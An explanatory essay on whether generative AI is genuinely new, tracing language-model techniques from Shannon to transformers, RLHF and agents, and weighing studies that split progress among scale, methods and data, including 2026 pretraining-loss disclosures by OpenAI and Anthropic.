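# Is Generative AI a New Capability or a Repackaging of Earlier Technology?

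## What generative AI is built from, and what "new" could mean

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a very large body of examples and uses them to produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. Its best-known form is the large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Researchers had worked on language models for decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to anyone with a web browser, at the end of November 2022. Newspapers and much of the public saw it as a breakthrough, but some of the people who had built the field disagreed.

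The best-known objection came in January 2023 from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative," he told a small online gathering of press and executives, according to ZDNet's report, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. He traced those techniques to earlier work. ChatGPT uses the transformer, a network design from Google. It learns by self-supervision, in which the training text supplies the right answers, an approach LeCun had advocated since before OpenAI existed. Yoshua Bengio had built the first neural language model about twenty years earlier. Tuning with human feedback came, LeCun said, from Google's DeepMind unit. He credited OpenAI with good engineering, of the kind that produced IBM's Watson, the computer that competed on the quiz show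 Jeopardy! in 2011.

LeCun also held that Google, Meta and half a dozen start-ups had very similar technology. Whether a technique is new is a separate question from how many laboratories have it. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"* collects tweets he posted after the event, in which he explained that he was criticizing the public belief that OpenAI's technology was unique and far ahead of everyone else's, not OpenAI's own work or claims. He said Google and Meta had no such chatbot on the market because they had more to lose from a system that makes things up.

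The family tree is mostly right but needs two corrections. The 2017 paper that established learning from human preferences for modern neural networks had authors at OpenAI as well as DeepMind. In 2018, OpenAI also trained a transformer as a general text predictor and then adapted it to other tasks, an approach that led to ChatGPT. By 2023 that recipe was shared across the field, as LeCun said, but part of it had started at OpenAI.

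Carpenter (2023) replied within a day or so of the ZDNet story in a Fortune column, *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'* Carpenter granted that AI researchers generally agreed with LeCun, but called the claim half the story. Meta had released two language models of its own in 2022. The chatbot BlenderBot 3 was sometimes incoherent and sometimes offensive, and Meta withdrew the demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Carpenter argued that ChatGPT had caught on because it had reached a certain threshold of reliability and people liked using it. Anonymous readers commenting on Slashdot's *ChatGPT 'Not Particularly Innovative' and 'Nothing Revolutionary', Says Meta's Chief AI Scientist* (2023) compared it to the iPhone, another product whose parts had all existed before. One of them considered ChatGPT a minor embellishment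 on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, but still thought it had crossed some threshold.

These replies rely on the general argument that a combination of old parts can do what no part did alone. This is true of every machine, including a bicycle, so it does little to show that generative AI is new. A more useful claim to test is that generative AI does things no *earlier combination* could do. The iPhone comparison doesn't help test this, because it concerns what people buy. To see what a test would involve, we need to know what the parts are.

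### How such a system is made

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To write, the program draws a word from the distribution, appends it to the text, and computes the distribution for the next word. In practice the units are *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A large language model is still a language model in exactly this sense, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

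The idea goes back to 1951, when the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a text. In one experiment, a reader guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Later programs used n-gram models, which count how often each word follows the one or two words before it. *History, Development, and Principles of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, dates such statistical models to the 1990s. These models could not use much more context because nearly every long sequence they were given was missing from the text they had counted. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word sequences, and no library is large enough to show how often each occurs.

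Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent (2000), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, found a way round this. Their neural network learned to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar words getting similar lists, and computed the next-word probabilities from those lists. A network trained on "the cat slept on the rug" can then give a sensible probability to "the dog slept on the carpet", even though it has never seen that sentence. On two bodies of text, the network clearly beat one of the best three-word counting models of the day. In the fuller journal version, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) described the gain as generalisation, because each training sentence informs the model about an exponential number of others. LeCun was referring to this model, and he was right that it was tiny by later standards.

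Training uses a score called the *loss*, which is the average of −log P(actual next word) over a text the model has not seen. A model that gave every actual word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers also quote *perplexity*, which is e raised to the loss (with natural logarithms) and is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Training consists of computing the loss on a batch of text, slightly changing all the network's adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this many times.

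Before the transformer, the usual networks for text were recurrent. They processed a sentence one position at a time, and each step needed the result of the last, so they were poorly suited to graphics chips, which do thousands of operations at once. Researchers had already fitted recurrent networks with *attention*, a mechanism that draws directly on any other word in the text, however far away. Bengio co-authored the 2014 paper that introduced it for translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which uses attention without recurrence.

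It works as follows. For each position the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The position of a pronoun, say, can in this way draw heavily on the noun it stands for. In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

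where softmax is the function that produces the weights, and dividing by the square root of the key length dₖ keeps the products from growing so large that learning stalls. When a transformer generates text, a mask blocks the positions still to come, so that each prediction depends only on earlier words.

All positions do this at once in training, so the number of sequential steps stays constant as the text gets longer, whereas in a recurrent network it grows with the length. The number of comparisons, however, grows with the square of the length. Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation. From English to German it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. This was more than two points above the best earlier result. They estimated that the training took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, under a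 third of what the best earlier system had needed. The transformer improved translation, but its ability to benefit from more hardware mattered more for what followed.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of it. The model is trained once on this general task, using free examples from the internet, and then adapted to particular tasks. This approach predates transformers. Computer vision had worked this way for about a decade with labelled pictures, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes significant progress from around 2012 in using simple prediction tasks to learn lists of numbers that represent words. In 2018, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT applied the approach to whole transformers. GPT learned to predict the next word, while BERT learned to fill in missing words.

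Adapting such a model to a new task still meant assembling thousands of labelled examples and training it further on them. With GPT-2 (2019, 1.5 billion parameters), OpenAI tried putting a description or a few examples of the task in the input text and letting the model continue it. For instance, a prompt might list several English phrases with their French translations and end with an untranslated English phrase, so that the natural continuation is its translation. The researchers called this *in-context learning*, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. It worked poorly, with GPT-2 correctly answering 4% of the questions in a standard test of general knowledge.

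Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested a larger model, GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters and the same architecture as GPT-2, except for a change to the attention pattern in some layers. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is more than ten thousand times as many as the 2017 translation model used. Loss kept falling along the same smooth curve as for smaller models. On the general-knowledge test, GPT-3 got 14.6% right from the question alone and 29.9% with examples in the prompt, still well short of the 44.5% achieved by a system with special training and a store of documents to search. It correctly predicted the last word of a long passage 86.4% of the time, compared with the previous best of 68%.

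The clearest evidence that the examples in the prompt mattered comes from a task Brown and colleagues invented, in which GPT-3 had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space was inserted between each of its letters. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with many. Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in web text, so GPT-3 probably wasn't recalling the answers from its training data. However, it could hardly ever restore a reversed word.

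Nobody had specifically trained for in-context learning, but Brown and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They had seen a weak version in GPT-2 and built GPT-3 to test whether it would grow with scale. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a survey by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford, therefore overstates the case when it describes in-context learning as neither specifically trained for nor anticipated.

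A model that has only been pretrained, called a *base model*, continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Post-training* covers all the later steps that make it follow instructions, reason or act. The simplest is instruction tuning, which trains the model further on written instructions paired with good answers. Google researchers showed in 2021 that this helps even with kinds of task absent from the tuning set. Learning from human preferences takes three steps. First, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Next, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, in *reinforcement learning*, the language model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, here a high score from the reward model.

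OpenAI and DeepMind had used this procedure on simulated robots and video games in a joint 2017 paper. OpenAI then applied it to GPT-3 in a system called InstructGPT, which it described in early 2022. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter base model. ChatGPT followed later that year, trained by nearly the same method, with conversations in the training data. LeCun thought little of the step, writing in a tweet that Digital Trends reproduced that human feedback mitigated the most frequent mistakes but did not fix the real problem, invented facts.

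His deeper complaint, quoted most fully in Digital Journal's *ChatGPT*, was that such systems were "completely reactive" because they took in a few thousand words and produced the next token without planning ahead or breaking a complex task into simpler ones. This was a fair description in January 2023. Two later additions are directly relevant to it.

One component is reinforcement learning for reasoning. In 2022, Google researchers found that models do better on arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI trained its o1 model, introduced in September 2024, to write out long working before its answer. In areas such as mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, and training reinforces the kinds of working that lead to correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025. Reinforcement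 learning is decades older than both, and DeepMind's Go-playing programs had made it famous in 2016. Researchers still disagree about whether it gives a language model abilities that the base model lacked, which is a question for experiments.

The other addition is tools. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. The model still only predicts text. When it writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software, called the *harness*, carries it out and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web this way in December 2021, and in October 2022 researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

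A harness can let a language model answer questions it could not answer reliably alone. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) asked how a language model could ever tell anyone what 1,256 Indian rupees are worth in Danish kroner. Apple's assistant Siri looks up the exchange rate in a database and multiplies, but GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic and had no natural way of reaching a database. Agents now routinely answer such questions the same way Siri does. The database lookup they rely on is older than any neural language model, and the model's role is to work out from an ordinary sentence which lookup to make.

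| Part | Date | Origin | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text from the preceding text | 1951 | Shannon | A measure of how predictable English is |
| Neural language model | 2000–2003 | Bengio and colleagues | Sensible probabilities for word sequences absent from the training text |
| Attention | 2014 | Bengio's group in Montreal | Direct links between distant words |
| Transformer | 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues, Google | Training on all positions at once |
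| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | A training signal for goals that are hard to write down |
| Pretrained transformers | 2018 | OpenAI (GPT), Google (BERT) | One model as the starting point for many tasks |
| Pretraining at scale | 2019–2020 | OpenAI (GPT-2, GPT-3) | Learning a task from examples in the prompt |
| Instruction tuning | 2021–2022 | Google, OpenAI | Answers to requests in place of continuations |
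| Tools and agents | from 2021 | OpenAI, Princeton, Google | Searching, calculating and acting in several steps |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | from 2024 | OpenAI, DeepSeek | Long working-out before an answer |

### Three things "new" could mean

The dispute over ChatGPT had a precedent in 2021. Bommasani and colleagues proposed the name "foundation models" for large pretrained models that serve as the basis for many applications, and spoke of a paradigm shift. They also conceded on the first page of their introduction that technologically such models "are not new", since deep neural networks and self-supervised learning had existed for decades. Marcus and Davis, two long-standing critics of the approach, replied that only the term was new, so both sides agreed that the method was not new.

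They disagreed about what the models could do. Stanford CRFM's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a reply to the critics, argued that standard ideas at very large scale had produced surprising abilities. Marcus and Davis compared the same abilities to parlour tricks, sometimes impressive but prone to unpredictable failure. They noted that BERT completes both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". When given a story in which someone adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued with the drinker's death. Later models do not make these mistakes, but the examples were the right kind of evidence because the dispute was about ability, and the age of self-supervised learning had no bearing on it.

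A generative AI system can be new in three separate senses. It is new in *method* if it uses a design or training procedure that did not exist before, which can be checked against the dated literature. It is new in *ability* if it does a task, at a stated level of reliability, that no earlier system did, which can be checked by giving old and new systems the same task. It is new in *use* if people or organisations do things with it that they previously did another way or not at all, which can be checked with adoption records or workplace trials.

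GPT-3's arithmetic shows that a new ability can appear without a new method or a new use. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same data by the same procedure, and tested each on several kinds of sums with worked examples in the prompt. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions right about half the time. The largest got all of them right, and 80% of three-digit additions. Memorization does not explain this, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test appeared in the training text, and wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, a mistake people make when they work out a sum. The ability had no practical use, since any pocket calculator adds better.

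Calculators could add long before language models, but no earlier machine had learned addition as a by-product of predicting web text and taken its instructions in plain English. Anyone who claims that an ability is new has to name the earlier systems they are comparing it with. Much of the argument since 2023 has been between people who had different systems in mind.

ChatGPT in its first weeks was close to the opposite case. It changed who used language models and what they used them for, but its method differed little from InstructGPT's. Its abilities, as far as anyone had measured them, were near those of models that OpenAI was already selling to software developers.

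The three claims also lead to different expectations about products. If only the packaging was new in 2022, some useful products should have existed earlier, and some did. Google was using BERT in its search engine by 2021, and that same year GitHub released Copilot, which completes programmers' code with an OpenAI model; Bommasani and colleagues mention both. Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* counted more than 300 tools based on GPT-3 at the start of 2023, most of them for businesses. On this view, rivals with the same parts should also have caught up quickly once they tried. After that, the pace of useful products would depend more on design, trust and access to customers than on research.

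If the ability was new, developers could start building products that depend on it only once it arrived. Well-packaged earlier products should have disappointed people because the model was not good enough. A shortage of good products soon after the ability arrived is weak evidence against the technology, since hardly anyone has had time to build them. The same would apply to each further ability and the products that depend on it. If the method was also new, we would expect one firm to have no competitors for a while, until others learned how it is done. LeCun's remark that half a dozen start-ups had similar technology is evidence against such a period in 2022.

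The early products do not clearly separate the effects of packaging from those of ability. The 300 tools show that GPT-3 was good enough to build on, but most of the public showed little interest in them for over two years. An unreliable model would explain that as well as poor packaging would. ChatGPT also differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 in more than its chat window, because its model had gone through a further round of post-training. Galactica's withdrawal is just as hard to interpret. Carpenter attributed it to poor quality, while LeCun maintained that Galactica fabricated less than ChatGPT did and had met a hostile public. The list of parts does not explain why one model became a successful product and another did not, which is a question about how products are made.

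Every technique in ChatGPT was in print before its release, most had come from several laboratories, and the oldest idea in it was seventy-one years old. LeCun's statement is therefore correct as he worded it. But the age of the techniques doesn't settle whether an ability is new, because abilities depend on the whole system, including its size and training. GPT-3 and its 13-billion-parameter version would have the same entry in every row of the table above, but only the full-size GPT-3 could reliably add 48 and 76.

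## Studies that divide the gains among scale, methods and data

GPT-3 and its smaller versions differed only in size, but most language models differ from one another in more than size. From 2012 onwards, developers built larger networks, trained them on more and better text, and changed their design, often all in the same model. Whether generative AI is old technology on bigger computers depends on how much each of these changes contributed, which researchers have tried to measure.

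### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. OpenAI researchers published the first influential ones for language models in 2020. The version that became standard comes from a 2022 DeepMind study, usually called Chinchilla after the model the researchers built to test it:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

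Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants, which researchers find by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to the results. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is a penalty for the limited size of the network, and the third is a penalty for the limited amount of text. Each penalty shrinks as the network or the text grows, but each further reduction of the same size requires a larger increase than the last.

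With the constants DeepMind published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text give it a size penalty of 0.06 and a text penalty of 0.25. Too little text hurt GPT-3 much more than too few parameters. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so OpenAI could have used the same compute to train a network of 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. The size penalty would have risen to 0.09 and the text penalty would have fallen to 0.18, reducing their sum from 0.31 to 0.27.

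Researchers measure such an improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match the new one. By the same formula, a model with the better balance could have matched GPT-3's loss with a little under 40% of GPT-3's compute. Dividing the compute budget differently therefore gives a gain of about 2.6, without a new kind of network.

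Gains from methods and gains from scale multiply. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given loss every 8 months, and the compute in large training runs grows 4.1 times a year, then over four years methods contribute six halvings, a factor of 2⁶ = 64, and scale contributes 4.1⁴ ≈ 283. Both rates are close to published estimates. The combined gain is equivalent to training with the old methods on 64 × 283 ≈ 18,000 times the compute. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms, which gives 58% for scale and 42% for methods. With DeepMind's constants, an 18,000-fold increase in compute removes only about 78% of the penalties.

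### How the gains since 2012 divide

The best-known estimate of the real rates comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and could use 231 models in the analysis. All the evaluations measured loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They then fitted the scaling formula with one addition. In their version each parameter and each token counts for more with every calendar year, so that the effective size of a model is

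N_eff = N × e^(a × (year − reference year))

and likewise for text. Whatever improvement size and quantity of text do not explain, the fit assigns to the date, and this remainder is what they call algorithmic progress. They compared about 90 variants by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred one, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

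Their estimates, extended over 2014 to 2023, imply that better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues also divided up the fall in loss using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Their split for four pairs of models follows, with small rounding differences.

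| Older model | Newer model | More parameters | More text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 10.7% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is the recurrent design that led the field before the transformer. Across all the comparisons, scale accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement and methods for 5 to 40%. By these figures, GPT-3 was better than the 2018 transformers almost entirely because it was bigger and was trained on more text.

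The percentages are less certain than they look. New methods and bigger computers tended to arrive together, so it is hard to separate their effects with any statistical fit. No model in the collection shows a 22,000-fold saving directly. The share credited to "better methods" also includes gains from better text, because the fit does not separate the effect of a cleaner dataset from that of an algorithm that learns more from the same data. The study also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining.

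Even so, the yearly rate has held up reasonably well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools it with three other estimates. One is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. After the effect of cheaper hardware is removed, this estimate is about a threefold improvement a year for models that anyone can download, close to the 2.7-fold improvement implied by an 8.4-month halving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates faster rates for Meta's Llama models, fivefold or eightfold a year depending on the measure. That calculation assumes that methods improve small and large models at the same rate, but there was too little data to check this.

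Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did check it, using experiments instead of historical records. They took a small modern transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the way it marks word positions or the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and measured how much compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding generous estimates from other papers for the innovations they had not tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

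Varying the size of the networks revealed most of the missing gain. At an easy loss target the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a harder one it needed 29 times as much. At the compute levels of 2017 the gap was a factor of about 77. A transformer without the improvements of later years gained from extra compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one. The transformer therefore differs from the tweaks that followed it in that its advantage grows with the amount of compute.

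A little algebra shows why. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C⁻ᵃ for the old design and as C⁻ᵇ for the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute-equivalent gain gives

gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

which rises with C even if nobody invents anything further.

The gain from rebalancing parameters and text also depends on scale. Under the 2020 scaling laws, most of any extra compute should go into parameters. DeepMind's 2022 study found that text should grow as fast as parameters, and the earlier approach becomes less efficient as the compute budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gains from transformers and rebalancing to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. Moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a factor of 352, rebalancing 3.7 and everything else about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. On a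 logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total.

The factor of 352 could be counted under either "method" or "scale", because it depends on both. A laboratory that bought the computers but kept its LSTMs would have had none of it, while one that adopted every new method but stayed at 10¹⁶ operations would have gained perhaps 20-fold from all of them combined, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives for hardware over ten years. The percentage credited to each therefore depends partly on how the shared gain is counted.

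Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the baseline. They consider a series of ever-larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer. Much of what Ho and colleagues recorded as steady progress over time may therefore be the effect of one invention, the transformer in 2017, which became more valuable as budgets grew.

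This result gives some support to both sides of the 2023 dispute. LeCun's point about the age of the techniques looks stronger, since most of the measured efficiency came from a five-year-old design. But the same computers would have achieved far less with the networks of 2016, so the claim that "it is only scale" seems less plausible. The result also qualifies LeCun's remark that half a dozen companies had similar technology, because a company with a large budget gains more from a published method than other companies using the same method.

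The pattern is more reliable than the exact multiples. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's number, and the factor of 352 comes from extending two fitted lines far beyond the data. The two innovations still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is a quarter larger or smaller. A more serious problem is that researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain some of that shortfall, as could an overestimate by Ho and colleagues. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for the tendency of newer models to be larger might lower their figure about tenfold.

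Neither study separates data from methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate them directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public dataset. They then trained models using combinations of the two from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text and the reverse. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice, because loss on one fixed text would not have been a fair measure for models with such different training data. These scores are noisier than loss.

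At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved results as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and better models as much as 3.7 times. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so a new model recipe did not need new data to work. The 2019 dataset was about nine billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, dataset builders were starting from scrapes of the whole web and training a separate program to predict which pages would make a model better. Selecting data this way is also a technique, but LeCun's family tree and most histories of the field leave it out.

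Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. As networks and computing clusters grow, training tends to break down: the signals that adjust the parameters explode or vanish, memory runs out, or the run becomes impossibly slow. In their view, model research contributed mainly by removing these obstacles, which made it possible to use large amounts of compute. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took, does not measure that contribution.

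The data figure may also shrink at larger scale. A small network has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to repeat the same pages many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a study that compared datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. Most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, though the creators of one new dataset reported a tenfold gain.

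Multiplying Patel and Han's two figures gives about a 44-fold reduction in required compute over six years, or a halving every 13 months. This is slower than the 8.4 months reported by Ho and colleagues, which is expected if the benefits of new methods grow with scale. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain from model changes after 2019 also fits the finding that most improvements since the transformer have been small. The experiments therefore agree more closely than their headline results suggest, but only for models that are tiny by 2026 standards.

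### The laboratories' own loss records

Outsiders had little evidence about the largest models until November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its own series. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explained this decision by arguing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because likely text can be stored in fewer bits. On this view, loss is the best single measure of progress, and post-training and harnesses make use of what pretraining has produced.

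*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These are averages over a collection of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. The corresponding perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, which are low because code is repetitive.

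Two days later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth would not produce this acceleration. If compute and methods improve by the same factor every year, the penalties in the scaling formula shrink by a constant percentage, so loss falls by less each year.

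The loss of OpenAI's models fell unevenly before 2026. It dropped from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. The decline resumed with GPT-5.3 and has been steep since.

Some of the chart's shape could come from how the models were measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the newer models look worse than they were and exaggerate the standstill. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test collection is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the bend was an artifact, and objected that recent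 models train on more code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides evidence on Ord's second point. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with downloadable weights on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material. The three measurements correlated strongly, and the relationship between loss and ability changed little depending on which one was used. This weakens Ord's objection but does not rule it out, because OpenAI's training data may have shifted towards code more than the training data of the models Ivanov tested.

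The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 could be a modest improvement or a huge one, depending on E, the floor, which nobody knows for this collection of code. At the rate DeepMind's formula lowers the penalties when a developer uses compute in the best way, the fall would correspond to about 3 times as much compute if the floor were zero, 19 times if it were 0.5, and over 70 times if it were 0.6.

The bend can be read as the start of something new. Mowshowitz takes the record as further reason to think that AI progress is accelerating and will keep accelerating. Pachocki's post, as overfeed.news reports, raises the possibility of an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that AI itself would contribute to those discoveries. That forecast, however, concerns 2027 and does not explain what happened in February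 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The interval between Spud and GPT-6.2 was five or six months, long enough for a large training run. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used computers that had been waiting for a method that worked. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that it is the "null hypothesis to beat".

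The loss figures so far support gw's account. Loss fell from 0.91 at GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 0.76 when the record was published in November 2026, an average of about 0.04 a year. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. The pace is therefore not unusual when the standstill is included, and the ratio of seven is due in large part to how little happened before 2026. But equal falls become harder to achieve as a model approaches the floor, so an average pace at this stage is still an achievement.

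Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help to settle the matter. If the new models lie on the old line, OpenAI's improvement came from more compute. If they lie well below it, the methods or the data got better, though the chart would not show whether that happened through two years of accumulated research or a sudden advance. Later models will help too, because on gw's account the steep fall should ease once OpenAI has used up its backlog of delayed work.

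Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Loss falls over time in both, so continued gains from pretraining are probably not peculiar to OpenAI's code collection.

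Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, presented the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

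Both laboratories published these numbers as part of a debate about limiting the pace of AI development. That could make future numbers less informative, because developers may have a reason to make their models look weak. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss and could still be extremely capable. Developers had no such reason to make their earlier models look weak.

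### The prediction that pretraining had run its course

In late 2024 many people in the field thought that this kind of progress was ending. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a conference talk that December he predicted that pretraining in its existing form would end, because computing power was growing faster than the supply of training data from the internet. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors. It disappointed many users, and Sutskever's prediction seemed to be coming true.

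OpenAI's record suggests a different explanation for the disappointment: the larger model gave a poor return on the money spent. GPT-4.5's loss was clearly lower than GPT-4's and about the same as GPT-5.5 reached much later, so the larger model improved as the scaling formula predicts. But reasoning models were improving quickly at the time, and a unit of compute probably added more ability in post-training than in pretraining. Very large models were also expensive to run on the hardware then available. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

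The predictions were therefore fairly accurate about OpenAI's releases but wrong about what pretraining could still do. Raschka, who argued in 2025 that pretraining was boring but not plateauing, reads the record as confirmation. His view is compatible with the flat stretch Mowshowitz describes, because a technique can keep working while a company puts most of its effort elsewhere. When OpenAI returned to pretraining in 2026, loss fell again.

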